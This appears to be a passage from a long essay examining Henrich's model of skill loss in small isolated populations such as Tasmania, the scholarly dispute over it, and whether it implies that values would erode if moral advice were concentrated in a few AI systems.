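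Popular accounts tend to drop this distinction. Crenson's *Scientists can't decide if shoulders of giants were broader* lists boomerangs, nets and warm clothing among the things Tasmanians made 8,000 years ago. By contrast, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, who reject Henrich's explanation, accept bone points as the only artefact that Tasmanians definitely stopped making (*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, 2016).

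Several archaeologists have argued that the Tasmanians had no use for some of the missing tools. Fish, for example, may not have been worth catching where seals were plentiful. Henrich responds with the example of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. It is further from the equator than Tasmania but has similar winds and vegetation, and its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. Yet they had fishing nets, barbed spears, bows, sewn capes and bark canoes with proper paddles. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and they tied with the Tasmanians for last place in a comparison of food-getting tools among 23 foraging societies. These cases make it harder to blame the climate, but they are too few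 to show that population was the cause.

### Copying the best person badly

In Henrich's model, $N$ people each have some level of skill at a task such as making nets. In every generation, each learner finds the most skilled person alive and tries to copy them. Real learners often choose worse role models, but Henrich makes this assumption because it favours improvement, which makes a decline in spite of it more striking.

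Most copies are worse than the original, though a few are better, through luck or a successful experiment. Henrich models the results with a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer upper tail and often arises from repeatedly taking the best of many attempts. The most common copy falls short of the role model by an amount $\alpha$, which is large when the skill is hard to imitate. The parameter $\beta$ measures how widely the copies vary, so it is small if learners all make much the same mistakes.

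Because the upper tail is longer, the average copy is slightly better than the most common one. The difference is $0.577\beta$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. The average copy therefore falls short of the role model by $\alpha - 0.577\beta$.

Learners also gain something, because they copy the best person and not an average one. To find the size of that gain, let $a$ be the most common skill level in the current generation. The chance that one person's skill is below $x$ is

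$$F(x) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a)/\beta}\right).$$

The best of $N$ people is below $x$ only if all of them are, and the chance of that is

$$F(x)^N = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-a-\beta\ln N)/\beta}\right).$$

This is the same curve, shifted upwards by $\beta \ln N$. So the best person is, on average, $\beta \ln N$ above the mean. Subtracting the average copying loss from this gain gives the change in mean skill per generation:

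$$\Delta\bar z = \beta\ln N - (\alpha - 0.577\beta) = -\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N).$$

Mesoudi's *Model 9* goes through the same derivation and checks it with simulations. Surprisingly, the formula shows that variation among the copies helps. If learners all made identical mistakes, nobody would surpass the role model, and the next generation would have nothing better to copy. A larger population also helps, but only through its logarithm, so doubling it adds about $0.69\beta$ per generation whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

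Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens at the critical population size

$$N^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 0.577}.$$

If $\alpha/\beta$ is 7, the skill needs about 620 learners. Each additional point multiplies that number by about 2.7, so a ratio of 8 requires about 1,670. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model in code, reports simulated critical sizes of about 639 for a ratio of 7 and 4,806 for a ratio of 9, close to the formula's 620 and 4,550.

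### Why simple skills last

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 1,000 potential learners for any one skill. He starts with the estimate of 4,000 inhabitants, leaves out the children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts. Leaving out older people, who were unlikely to learn anything new, lowers the number to 800. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians could also learn from people on the mainland, so $N$, the number of potential learners, was larger, though nobody knows by how much.

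The table compares the two skills at several population sizes. The first row only illustrates what $N$ might have been before isolation, and the last assumes that the five role models from the earlier calculations are the only people learning the skill.

| Learners | Change per generation, $\alpha/\beta = 7$ | Change per generation, $\alpha/\beta = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $+1.87\beta$ | $+0.87\beta$ |
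| 1,000 | $+0.48\beta$ | $-0.52\beta$ |
| 5 | $-4.81\beta$ | $-5.81\beta$ |

When the population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easier skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder one starts to decay. This is because only about one learner in 1,100 outdoes the role model at the easier skill, and about one in 3,000 at the harder. Among 1,000 learners, at least one will surpass the role model in 60 per cent of generations for the easier skill but in only 29 per cent for the harder, and in the other generations even the best learner will be less skilled than the role model.

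Taken literally, the formula implies that a decaying skill gets worse forever at a constant rate, which Mesoudi calls unrealistic. Henrich supposes instead that people gradually shift to simpler versions of the tool, which are easier to copy, until they reach one that their population can maintain. For example, they replace a barbed spear with a plain one, which isn't as good but which learners can make properly.

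In this model, "complex" means hard to copy, so an activity can be difficult without being complex. Henrich contrasts the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego with Tasmanian women's diving for crustaceans in cold water. Making an arrow took 14 steps, seven tools and four kinds of wood, and a small error could ruin it. Diving took strength and a lot of practice, but a beginner probably had less to gain from watching an expert. In the model, some crafts can also improve while others decay, and Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer during the period when the bone tools disappeared.

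The model explains how such a pattern could arise. It can't predict that bone tools in particular would disappear, because Henrich had no measurements of $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for any Tasmanian tool. He hoped experimental archaeologists would one day estimate them. The ratios of 7 and 8 are illustrations. If the ratio had been 5 for every tool, the same 1,000 people would have lost nothing.

### Why this is not drift

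Unlike the towns in the Wright-Fisher model, Henrich's learners always choose the best person as their role model. Selection is therefore about as strong as it could be, but skills still decline because the losses in copying are larger than the gains from choosing well. Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, describes the process as "the constant erosion of skills through imperfect learning" and treats cultural drift as a rival explanation.

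Whether anyone surpasses the role model in a given generation depends on luck, but the long-run direction of change does not. With 1,000 learners and a ratio of 8, mean skill falls by about $52\beta$ over a hundred generations, with a typical deviation of about $13\beta$. Under pure drift, the expected change would be zero.

Henrich argues that drift doesn't adequately explain Tasmania's lost technology. He grants that a few unlucky rounds of copying in a small group could eliminate barbed spears even though they are better than plain ones. But people can reinvent a lost tool far more easily than a population of animals can regain a lost gene. Under drift, he would expect tools to vanish, return, spread and perhaps vanish again, with different tools missing at different times. Drift therefore makes it hard to explain why people on a cold island went more than 3,000 years without bringing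 back bone tools or fishing. In his own model, someone may reinvent a good net many times, but each time the skill decays before it can leave archaeological evidence. He also argues that drift has no tendency to remove the most complex tools and can't explain why stone tools improved.

Henrich gives a persuasive account of what drift would look like. How well it explains the Tasmanian case depends on how many complex tools disappeared, and the excavated evidence covers only a few.

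The population size $N$ in this model also differs from the $N_e$ of the previous section. It counts the people who attempt the skill and could become the next role model. Henrich's learners all copy one person, so any two of them share a role model, and $N_e$ as Deffner and colleagues define it is 1. Yet skills can improve indefinitely if $N$ is large enough. Suppose a thousand towns all imitate one adviser's way of mediating between thieves and victims, with varying success, and the most successful town becomes the next adviser. Then $N$ is 1,000, although there is only one role model at a time. If the towns stop mediating for themselves and the next adviser always comes from among five AI systems, $N$ is 5. Concentration causes this kind of loss when it reduces the number of independent attempts, which it need not do.

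If values decayed in the way Henrich describes, the ones that survived would be the easiest to copy, and two separate societies of the same size would probably end up with similar values. Henrich's model therefore can't support Premise 1, which says that chance outweighs selection, even if he is right about Tasmania. At most it supports a different worry, that a world with few people practising moral judgement would keep only the simple parts of morality. Henrich regards drift as a useful explanation for parts of culture in which people don't try to copy the best, such as some styles of decoration. If values are like that, the Wright-Fisher model applies to them rather than the Tasmanian one.

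### Whether values meet the model's conditions

The model carries over to values only if learners agree on what is better and worse. Net makers can compare catches. Henrich counts a change in technology as a loss if it reduces what people gain relative to what they put in, for example the food a tool brings in relative to the work of making it. A council can count repeat thefts, but choosing to judge a penal policy by that count, rather than by fairness to the victim or mercy to the thief, is itself a value judgment. In most disagreements between values, people share no such ranking, and without one there is no best town for everyone to copy and "decline" has no clear meaning.

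Henrich shows that people can choose whom to copy without seeing the skill itself. They may copy whoever brings home the most game, including that hunter's arrow length and way of tracking. Selection then acts on each trait in proportion to how much it contributes to success. Towns could copy the penal policy of the richest town in the same way. But if the policy did nothing to make that town rich, and has no connection with anything that did, its selection term is zero and only copying errors change it.

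Values would also have to be hard to copy. A council can adopt a rule like "Forgive a first offence" without an apprenticeship. With a ratio of 2, the critical population is only about four learners, so even a tiny group could keep a rule that simple. It is much harder to learn to tell a frightened first offender from a practised liar, or to apply a long tradition of religious law to a case that nobody foresaw. These skills express values, and people within a tradition often agree on who is good at them, so a small community might lose them in the way Henrich describes.

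Finally, the model requires that copying errors mostly make the result worse. A badly copied arrow nearly always flies worse, but a badly copied norm about theft may come out slightly harsher or more lenient, and neither is worse unless one already accepts some standard. If errors are equally likely in either direction and nobody agrees on which is better, there is no reason to expect steady decline in a small population, only random change.

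Demanding norms may be an exception. People who learn that they must help strangers could easily remember it as a duty to help strangers when convenient, because the weaker version is easier to follow. Judged by the original norm, such errors are changes for the worse. This resembles the predictable slide towards old inclinations that Hanson describes, and it would be a reason to expect small communities to keep easy norms better than strict ones. But Henrich's evidence is about tools and doesn't show that norms erode in this way.

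The Tasmanian record does show one change of attitude. The islanders readily accepted other things from Europeans but refused fish with evident disgust. Henrich suggests that the disgust came after fishing had ended, because children who never see anyone eat fish have no reason to get over their reaction to something cold, slimy and smelly. He reports feeling a similar disgust at the insect larvae that his hosts in the Peruvian Amazon ate as snacks. If he is right, the attitude changed because people lost the practice that had sustained the old one, without anyone miscopying a value. A town that forgot how to mediate disputes might likewise come to find forgiveness repugnant. Losing skills could then affect values even where values themselves don't fit the model, though a single example of disgust at food is weak evidence for this.

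### Copying without error

Digital copying removes the cause of the decline. A developer can make an exact copy of the numbers that determine an AI model's behaviour. Henrich notes that under perfect replication both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero. The mean change is then zero for every population size, so there is no critical size, and three copies preserve a skill as well as three million. A complex moral tradition that once needed thousands of practitioners could survive in a single file for as long as somebody kept it and had a machine to run it on.

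Exact copying also rules out the lucky errors that let learners surpass their role model, so any improvement must come from another source. People who learn from an AI system still make mistakes, as do apprentices with a good teacher, even if both make fewer than they would alone. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for its users. In their example of heavy reliance on AI, it halves both, which leaves the critical population size unchanged and halves the speed of any gain or loss.

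Developers also regularly replace their models with newly trained ones, which are not exact copies of the old. How much of the old model's moral skill survives depends on the training, so $\alpha$ may return at each replacement. Even without replacements, exact copying would preserve any values the original had acquired by chance. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson points out that digital minds made in our image would take their key norms and values from their culture, which might itself have too little variety and selection.

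## The evidence against the Tasmanian explanation, and the replies

Henrich's model shows how isolation could have caused the Tasmanians to lose some of their tools. Since 2006, archaeologists and anthropologists have argued about whether it did. Some of their objections concern only Tasmania, but others apply to any argument that something valuable will disappear because the number of people or AI systems is small.

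### Bone points and harder crafts

The anthropologist Dwight Read argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the islanders may simply have had the tools they needed. He distinguishes the motor skill a task requires from the knowledge, and he weighs the time people spend learning a skill against its benefits. When people change how they get food, or adopt another technology, an old skill may no longer be worth the practice. They will then drop it, however many experts there are to copy. The Tasmanian dates fit this reasonably well, because fish bones and bone tools disappear from the sites within a few centuries of each other. But they would fit equally well if people had given up fishing because they could no longer make the equipment.

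Vaesen and colleagues raise a more damaging objection. In Henrich's model, a population that becomes too small loses the skills that are hard to copy and keeps the easy ones. But bone points, the one artefact the Tasmanians definitely abandoned, were easy to make. The maker broke a long bone and rubbed the broken end on a rough surface. Long after they stopped making them, the Tasmanians wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. They also mined ochre, strung necklaces of pierced shells, and passed on many songs, dances and creation stories. Much of this looks harder to learn than making a bone point, although nobody has measured how hard any of it is to copy.

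Henrich, Boyd and seven colleagues replied later that year, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), that one has to consider everything a tool was part of. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows at all, and what they know about arrows becomes useless. If Tasmanians used bone points to make fitted clothing, as the wear marks suggest, then they may have lost tailoring, which is much harder than sharpening a bone. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the loss of fitted clothing, which archaeologists haven't found, rather than of bone points, which they have. Henrich and colleagues left the rest of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and added that, theoretically, "little hinges on this single example".

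The timing is also a problem for the explanation. The sea had cut the island off by about 10,000 years ago, and Vaesen and colleagues date the end of bone points to about 4,000 years ago, a gap of 6,000 years, or 240 generations of 25 years. In Henrich's formula, once the number of learners $N$ is below the critical size $N^*$, mean skill changes by $\beta\ln(N/N^*)$ in every generation, starting with the first. Suppose people abandon a craft when mean skill has fallen by $10\beta$, which is about eight times the standard deviation among learners. For that to take 240 generations, the population would have to be only about 4 per cent below the critical size. At half the critical size, it would take about 14 generations, or 360 years.

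So either bone points happened to be a craft that Tasmanians could almost sustain, or something else changed in the meantime. The population may have shrunk slowly, or people may have made successively simpler points. Henrich's explanation can fit the date with such additions, but it doesn't predict it.

The contrast between about 24 Tasmanian tools and hundreds on the mainland is weaker still. *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the publications Henrich cited for this contrast do not support it. Henrich told Collard and colleagues that the figures came from the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian tools with a combined "guesstimate" for the mainland. Adding together the tools of many peoples produces a long list even if each people has a short one. Collard and colleagues conclude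 that the Tasmanian repertoire was not dramatically simpler than those of other Aboriginal populations.

Their criticism doesn't affect the comparison of 23 foraging societies in which the Tasmanians tied for last place, because that comparison looked at societies individually. But it covered only food-getting tools, so it left out the baskets and shelters.

### Fire, and who wrote the record

Jones excavated shell middens in north-west Tasmania in the 1960s. In the 1970s he first proposed the story of decline, suggesting that a small population isolated for millennia might have forgotten how to fish and lost many of its tools and even the ability to make fire.

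The claim about fire is the most striking of the three and has the least evidence. A hearth shows that people had fire, but not how they lit it. Tasmanians carried smouldering sticks from camp to camp, so they seldom needed to start a fire from nothing. A visitor could easily have spent weeks with them without seeing anyone do it, so a visitor's not seeing it is poor evidence that nobody knew how.

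Similar doubts apply to much of what Europeans wrote about the islanders' possessions. George Augustus Robinson's journals from 1829 to 1834 are one of the main sources. He kept them while working for the colonial government to persuade the surviving Aboriginal people to leave their land, after violence and disease had already killed most of the population. People fleeing settlers leave some things behind and stop making others, so a list of what they were carrying in 1830 is weak evidence of what their grandparents could make. Both sides depend on these records, and Vaesen and colleagues take much of their evidence about cosmology and creation stories from the same journals.

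Aboriginal Tasmanians are a living people, though popular versions of the explanation often treat them as having dwindled and vanished. They take part in research on the island's archaeology, and some of the women still string shell necklaces. That craft survived the colonial period, when the population fell much further and faster than it could have when the sea rose. One craft proves little about the model, because necklace-making may be easy enough for a few families to maintain. But anyone who cites Tasmania as a place where a small population lost skills should also consider the skills it kept.

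### Whether people copy the best

Vaesen and colleagues also object to Henrich's model, which assumes that every learner copies the most skilled person alive. They simulated other ways of learning. When learners copied only a parent of the same sex, or only the most common behaviour, population size had no effect on skill. When learners copied people at random, population size had an effect only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues add that most field studies find that people in small-scale societies learn mainly from their parents.

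Henrich and colleagues reply that his 2004 paper had already covered the mixed case. If a fraction $p$ of learners copies the best person and the rest copy a parent, the change in mean skill per generation is

$$\Delta\bar z = p\,\bigl[-\alpha + \beta(0.577 + \ln N)\bigr].$$

With $p = 0$, nothing changes, whatever the population size. With any $p$ above zero, skill rises or falls more slowly than before, but the critical size stays the same. According to this reply, Vaesen and colleagues tested only the extreme case.

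The formula favors Henrich's argument, however. The case $p = 0$ implies that children who copy their parents lose nothing on average. Suppose instead that copying a parent is just as error-prone as copying the best person. The best learner in each generation will then come mainly from the $pN$ people who copied the previous best, and the critical size could be as high as $N^*/p$. If one learner in ten looks beyond the family, a skill with a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 7 may need as many as 6,200 learners, compared with 620 in Henrich's calculation. The reply is right that population size still matters, but the thousand or so Tasmanian learners could be above or below the critical size for the same skill, depending on these assumptions.

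Henrich and colleagues think that the field studies underestimate how often people learn from someone outside the family, because interviews mostly capture what people learned first. The Aka, foragers in Central Africa, told researchers that they had learned most skills from a parent of the same sex. But according to the same study, boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters and healing from prestigious shamans. The Aka had also recently adopted crossbows, which could not have spread if everyone copied only their parents. Henrich and colleagues conclude that people first learn from their parents and later switch to someone else if that person is clearly better.

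They also cite experiments in which people could either copy successful individuals or follow the majority. People copied success more often when some options clearly paid better, and followed the majority more often when all that mattered was matching everyone else. This supports the model for tools but weakens the case for applying it to values, because part of the point of many norms is that everyone follows the same one. A thousand towns that choose a penalty for theft mainly to match their neighbours are conforming, and Vaesen and colleagues found no effect of population size under pure conformity.

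Two further disputes turned out to matter less. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced Henrich's long-tailed distribution of skill with a bell curve and found the same result, with a somewhat lower risk of loss. In a study that Henrich and colleagues mention, the skills of Tongan women learning a weaving technique followed the long-tailed curve. The researcher used them to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for which Henrich had no Tasmanian measurements, and found that losses were plausible if the teachers were not skilled enough. Tongans had in fact lost this technique after European contact, and began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen.

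The other dispute is over what "complex" means. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) follows the social scientist Herbert Simon in defining complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. It finds a much smaller effect of population. Henrich and colleagues respond that the effect returns in this model when learners copy the best person. They add that in the other version, copying errors are often so large that choosing a good role model hardly helps.

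A more practical objection is that people can respond to declining skill in several ways. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group whose net fishers' catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 after an epidemic. Henrich assumes that they will turn to something simpler, such as a hand line. But there are fewer people to feed, so they might accept the smaller catch. They might also practise more, store food or trade with their neighbours. Since skill depends heavily on practice, a small population that cares enough about a craft can spend more time on it, and the same would apply to a moral tradition.

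### Toolkits and head counts

If the population explanation is right, larger populations should generally have more complex toolkits. Vaesen and colleagues looked for studies that tested this alongside at least one rival explanation and found eight, two of which supported the population explanation. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that toolkits were larger and more complex in the more populous of ten fisher-farmer groups in Oceania. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same among 40 farming and herding groups.

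The other six studies, mostly of hunter-gatherers, found no effect of population once they took other causes into account. In four of them, only environmental risk predicted how complex a toolkit was. The idea is that people whose food supply is likely to fail make more tools, and more specialised ones, to protect themselves. A fifth found that both risk and mobility mattered, and the sixth attributed the change it studied to ecological and demographic conditions other than population size.

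Vaesen and colleagues question even the two positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time smith becomes skilled through practice. Specialisation also reduces the number of people who attempt each craft. Complexity could therefore rise with total population while $N$ for a given craft falls, which is the reverse of what Henrich's model requires.

Henrich and colleagues dispute the score of six to two. They say that several of the negative studies use the same or very similar data and that one contains no empirical test. They also list eight studies that the count leaves out, including some on languages, apes and innovation in cities. Their main objection is that the negative studies used the recorded population of each local group, whereas the models are about the number of people who share information.

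This distinction matters a great deal in the studies of western North America. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same shell money and traded widely, but the analysis treated them as three separate populations. It also counted nine Shoshone groups separately, although Shoshone groups intermarried and met for rituals every year. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the tools in each American city and finding that the number doesn't depend on the city's population.

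The head counts were unreliable. Nearly all the hunter-gatherer studies took them from one compilation by Lewis Binford. Henrich and colleagues compared his figures for 15 groups with an older review of the census evidence, and only one figure matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, Binford gives 360 people and the older review gives 3,900. With errors that large, a study could easily miss a real effect.

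This reply rebuts much of the negative evidence but provides no positive evidence. Henrich and colleagues mention one promising alternative, a study of western American groups which found that neighbours had more similar technology even after allowing for ecology. That shows that tools spread through contact, but not that a larger pool of learners keeps better tools.

The reply also makes Tasmania more important than Henrich and colleagues allow. If contact makes head counts meaningless on a continent, the best tests are isolated places, where people can learn from almost no one but each other. Tasmania was about as isolated as any society on record. The ten groups in Oceania were less isolated, but they are better evidence because it takes a comparison of similar cases to show a pattern.

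The usual example of an increase in complexity is the spread of art, projectile weapons and other supposed signs of modern behaviour. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) extended Henrich's model and estimated when each region reached the population density that Europe had when these signs appeared there. Collard and colleagues point out that the estimated dates match the appearance of these signs in Africa and the Levant but not in much of Asia. Newer genetic estimates suggest that the European changes came when the population was unusually low. Henrich and colleagues reply that in such estimates a change in how groups were connected can look like a change in population size. Nobody has a good population estimate for 40,000 years ago, so this example can't settle the matter.

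In *Effective Population Size and the Effects of Demography on Cultural Diversity*, Premo (2016) used simulations to examine whether the mixed results came from the models or from what archaeologists inferred from them. He found that both natural and cultural selection weaken the link between head count and either diversity or average skill. The effect of head count can also vary from trait to trait because $N_e$ varies, as it did between the simulated foragers' two habits. Premo recommends testing the population explanation better rather than abandoning it.

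Population size is even less informative because a population's past also affects how many cultural traits it has. *The Driving Forces of Cultural Complexity* (Fogarty, Wakano and colleagues, 2016) reports simulations in which one population grows from 30 people to 530 while another shrinks from 530. The two can have different numbers of traits when they are the same size. Fogarty and colleagues also suggest how both sets of field results could be right. Risk would explain most of the differences between toolkits where environments vary and some are harsh, while the effect of population size would become visible where environments are similar and mild, as on the Oceanic islands.

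Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, reconcile them differently, with risk determining which tools people need and population limiting which tools they can keep. On that view, population matters only where people need more tools than they can keep, so the Tasmanian dispute again depends on Read's question of whether the islanders had any use for the missing tools.

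More recent work hasn't changed the balance of evidence much. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) still finds that surveys of hunter-gatherers favour risk over population density, and quotes Collard and colleagues' estimate that more than two-thirds of tests fail to support the population explanation. Researchers continue to use Henrich's model, and Zhong and colleagues applied it to AI in 2026.

### Experiments with small groups

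In a laboratory, researchers know exactly who can learn from whom. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, by four research teams, in which larger groups did better. In the best-known, published by Derex and others in 2013, groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people saw demonstrations of how to make a virtual arrowhead and a virtual fishing net. The net was harder to make but brought higher rewards. The larger the group, the less often its tools got worse and the more often they improved. Larger groups were also more likely to keep making both tools. Small groups often went back to making only arrowheads and never recovered the net, as Henrich supposed the Tasmanians had done with their own complex tools.

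Muthukrishna and others (2014) used chains of learners, in which each generation learned image editing or knot tying from the one before. Techniques deteriorated less often and improved more often when learners had more people to learn from. Caldwell and Millen (2010) compared very small groups and found no effect of size. Henrich and colleagues think the task in that study was probably too easy. The result would then fit the model, in which a population of almost any size can maintain an easy skill.

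*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) is harder to explain away. Its participants made paper planes after studying the planes of one, two or four predecessors. The planes flew further over the generations only when participants had one predecessor, even though those with two or four had better planes available to copy. An exploratory analysis suggests that studying several planes at once overloaded people's working memory, so they copied less selectively. Participants with one predecessor improved only about as much as people who worked alone, so much of their progress probably came from trial and error.

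Derex and Mesoudi warn that many of these experiments don't quite test Henrich's model. In the model, each learner picks one person from a large pool to learn from, whereas participants in most of the experiments could study several people and combine what they saw. A bigger group may therefore do better because it has more ideas to combine, even if nobody prevents a loss by finding the best individual to learn from.

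Another problem is that the laboratory groups differ in size by a larger factor than the Tasmanian populations. In Henrich's formula, going from 2 learners to 16 adds $2.1\beta$ of skill per generation. The fall that Vaesen tested for Tasmania, from 5,000 people to 2,000, comes from Henrich and removes only $0.9\beta$. Even if the model is right, the laboratory effect should be more than twice as large as the historical one, so an effect that is obvious in the student groups could be small in Tasmania. Five AI advisers are much closer in size to the student groups, if they really are the only ones practising the skill.

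### From numbers to independence

Despite these objections, most of the models and most of the experiments support the idea that a larger pool of learners can protect a skill that is hard to copy. The Tasmanian case adds little support, because the only certain loss there is an easy craft that people gave up thousands of years after they became isolated.

The models also differ on how much population size matters. In Henrich's model, it affects the gain or loss per generation only through its logarithm. In Fogarty and colleagues' simulations, the number of traits grows roughly in proportion to population until it approaches a ceiling. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), where groups can combine their inventions, small changes in population have disproportionately large effects on the number of traits. Even someone who accepted all three could not say how much culture a given fall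 in population would destroy.

For values, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Derex and Mesoudi discuss a study which found that larger populations don't have more complex folk tales. They argue that the population models never predicted that they would, because a more complicated story isn't necessarily better, while a more complicated tool usually is. Most norms are like stories in this respect, so the models give little reason to expect a world with few sources of values to have poorer values, except where good judgement is a difficult skill.

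Henrich and colleagues mention a case that resembles concentrated AI more closely than Tasmania does. In the Levant, during the fifth and again during the third millennium BCE, a few specialist potters who worked only for an elite used a wheel to shape their coiled pots. This was more efficient than working entirely by hand, but when social and economic upheavals struck the elites, the technique disappeared with them. It became permanent only later, when enough potters used it that it could survive such upheavals.

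The potters lost their technique because of what happened to their patrons, not because of its merits or copying errors. The case therefore illustrates Premise 1 better than Tasmania does, though it is only one craft in one region. It also shows that a head count can mislead, because ten times as many potters would have been no safer if they had all depended on the same elite. A hundred advice systems that run on one company's model are vulnerable in the same way.

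## Four ways a value can survive: selection, chance, deliberate choice and association with a winner

Neither selection nor drift caused the Levantine potters to lose the wheel along with their patrons. A variant can spread or disappear in at least two other ways, which Premises 1 and 2 leave out. People can deliberately choose or reshape a value as they pass it on. A value can also spread because the person, country or company that holds it wins for some other reason.

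Suppose that 500 of the thousand towns let religious minorities worship freely and the other 500 forbid it. A century later, all thousand are tolerant. This could have happened in four ways. Perhaps tolerance was selected, because the tolerant towns attracted skilled refugees and prospered, and their neighbours imitated their tolerance. Perhaps it spread by chance, as councils copied one another without caring about religion. Perhaps it was chosen deliberately, and each council that inherited a ban relaxed it before handing it on. Or perhaps it was associated with a winner, because the tolerant towns happened to own the silver mines and the other towns copied everything they did.

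### What selection rewards

Selection works through several channels, which reward different things. When towns imitate successful neighbours, a norm spreads if it improves results that outsiders can see, such as wages or public order. Hanson's post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes four more channels from the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022): conquest, immigration, survival in new environments and population growth. Conquest favours tolerance if tolerance lets a town recruit soldiers of every faith. Immigration favours it if people want to move to tolerant towns and adopt their norms. Population growth favours norms whose holders have many children and keep them in the community, and here tolerance could lose to strict sects.

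These effects can cancel out. Suppose tolerance gains 6 per cent per round of copying through imitation and loses 5 per cent through lower birth rates. With an effective population size of 50, either effect alone would outweigh chance, since $N_e s$ would be 3 or 2.5. Together they leave a net advantage of 1 per cent, which gives an $N_e s$ of only 0.5. Selection on a value can therefore be weak overall even when people care a great deal about its consequences.

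Values can spread by persuasion when people find the arguments for them convincing. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, tested a theory of how this happens on 33 moral issues, using repeated surveys from 94 societies. According to the theory, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal only to moral conservatives. Moral liberals therefore change their minds mostly in one direction. Conservatives are equally open to both sides, but as liberals shift, conservatives hear the liberals' new opinion more often and follow. The results supported the theory. Opinions that people could better justify by harm, fairness and liberty tended to gain support, especially in societies that rely heavily on such arguments.

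Their model also shows how large the advantage could be. Let $q$ be the share of liberals, and suppose that a liberal who holds the favoured opinion resists a fraction $a$ of the opposing arguments that would sway a conservative. If a round is long enough for everyone to hear one argument that could change their mind, adding up the changes among liberals and conservatives shows that the favoured opinion's share $p$ rises by at least

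$$q\,a\,p(1-p)$$

per round. This has the same form as $M$ in Kimura's derivation, so the opinion's selection coefficient is at least $qa$. With two-thirds liberals and $a = 0.3$, that is 20 per cent, which is just enough to bring $N_e s$ up to 1 with five role models.

Strimling and colleagues predict the direction and relative speed of change, and we can't infer how large $a$ is from a good fit on those. Their model also assumes a population so large that they can ignore chance, which would not hold for five advisers. But the study seriously challenges premise 2, because it finds a consistent direction of change in the sort of norm that the premise is about.

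### Chance and indiscriminate sampling

In Beatty's terms, councils sample religious policies indiscriminately if neither the policies nor their effects influence which towns the councils copy. If tolerance starts in 500 towns, it then has an even chance of taking over, and it might well lose if history ran again.

Millstein insists that drift is a process and never an outcome. *The difference between selection and drift* (2005) agrees that selection and drift are distinct but objects that a definition purely in terms of processes leaves most real biological cases uncategorised. Real cases of copying among towns would often be hard to classify too. A council may slightly prefer to copy prosperous towns, yet pick one of them because the mayor has a cousin there. Kimura's formula handles such mixtures without classifying them, since $M$ measures the consistent push and $V$ the noise.

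Selection can outweigh chance even in a small population. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, describe an earlier experiment in which groups of eight people played a drawing game in pairs, changing partners until everyone had played with everyone else. The players came to draw the same things in the same way. A later analysis found that the best explanation was that players kept their own drawings until they saw a better one, then switched. But a player can see at once that a drawing is simpler or cleverer, whereas the effects of a religious policy may take decades to appear.

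### Values that people reshape

A company that writes rules for how its model should discuss religion is deliberately choosing a value, not picking one at random. Its staff may start from values they learned elsewhere, but they argue about them, change them and train the model on the result.

Researchers in cultural evolution describe two related processes. In Boyd and Richerson's guided variation, people improve a trait through their own experience and others copy the improved version. In cultural attraction, people tend to reconstruct what they learn in similar ways because they share psychology or circumstances, so a trait converges on a few stable forms. Attraction need not involve a conscious decision. In the town example, a council may relax a ban on minority worship because enforcing it is expensive, or may remember the ban as milder than it was. Either way, tolerance can spread without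 anyone preferring tolerant towns as role models.

Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, groups both ideas under "biased transformation". He notes that some scholars match selection and transformation with the two terms of the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change. If $z$ is a trait and $w$ is the number of learners who copy its holder, the change in the average is

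$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Let $z$ be 1 for a tolerant town and 0 for an intolerant one. Suppose 400 of the thousand towns are tolerant and 600 towns copy them. The first term then adds 20 percentage points to the tolerant share. Of the 400 towns that copy an intolerant one, 100 become tolerant anyway by softening what they learned, so the second term adds 10 points and the new share is 70 per cent. Mesoudi warns that the second term corresponds exactly to transformation only when selection is very weak and doesn't depend on how common a trait is. The first term doesn't isolate selection either, because tolerant towns would produce the same covariance if they attracted extra imitators by luck or because of their silver.

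Transformation matters for premise 1 because it doesn't weaken in small populations. In Mesoudi's simulations, learners copied either the best person or a random one, then altered what they had learned, with or without a bias towards higher values of the trait. Selection raised the trait's value faster in larger populations, while population size made no difference to biased transformation.

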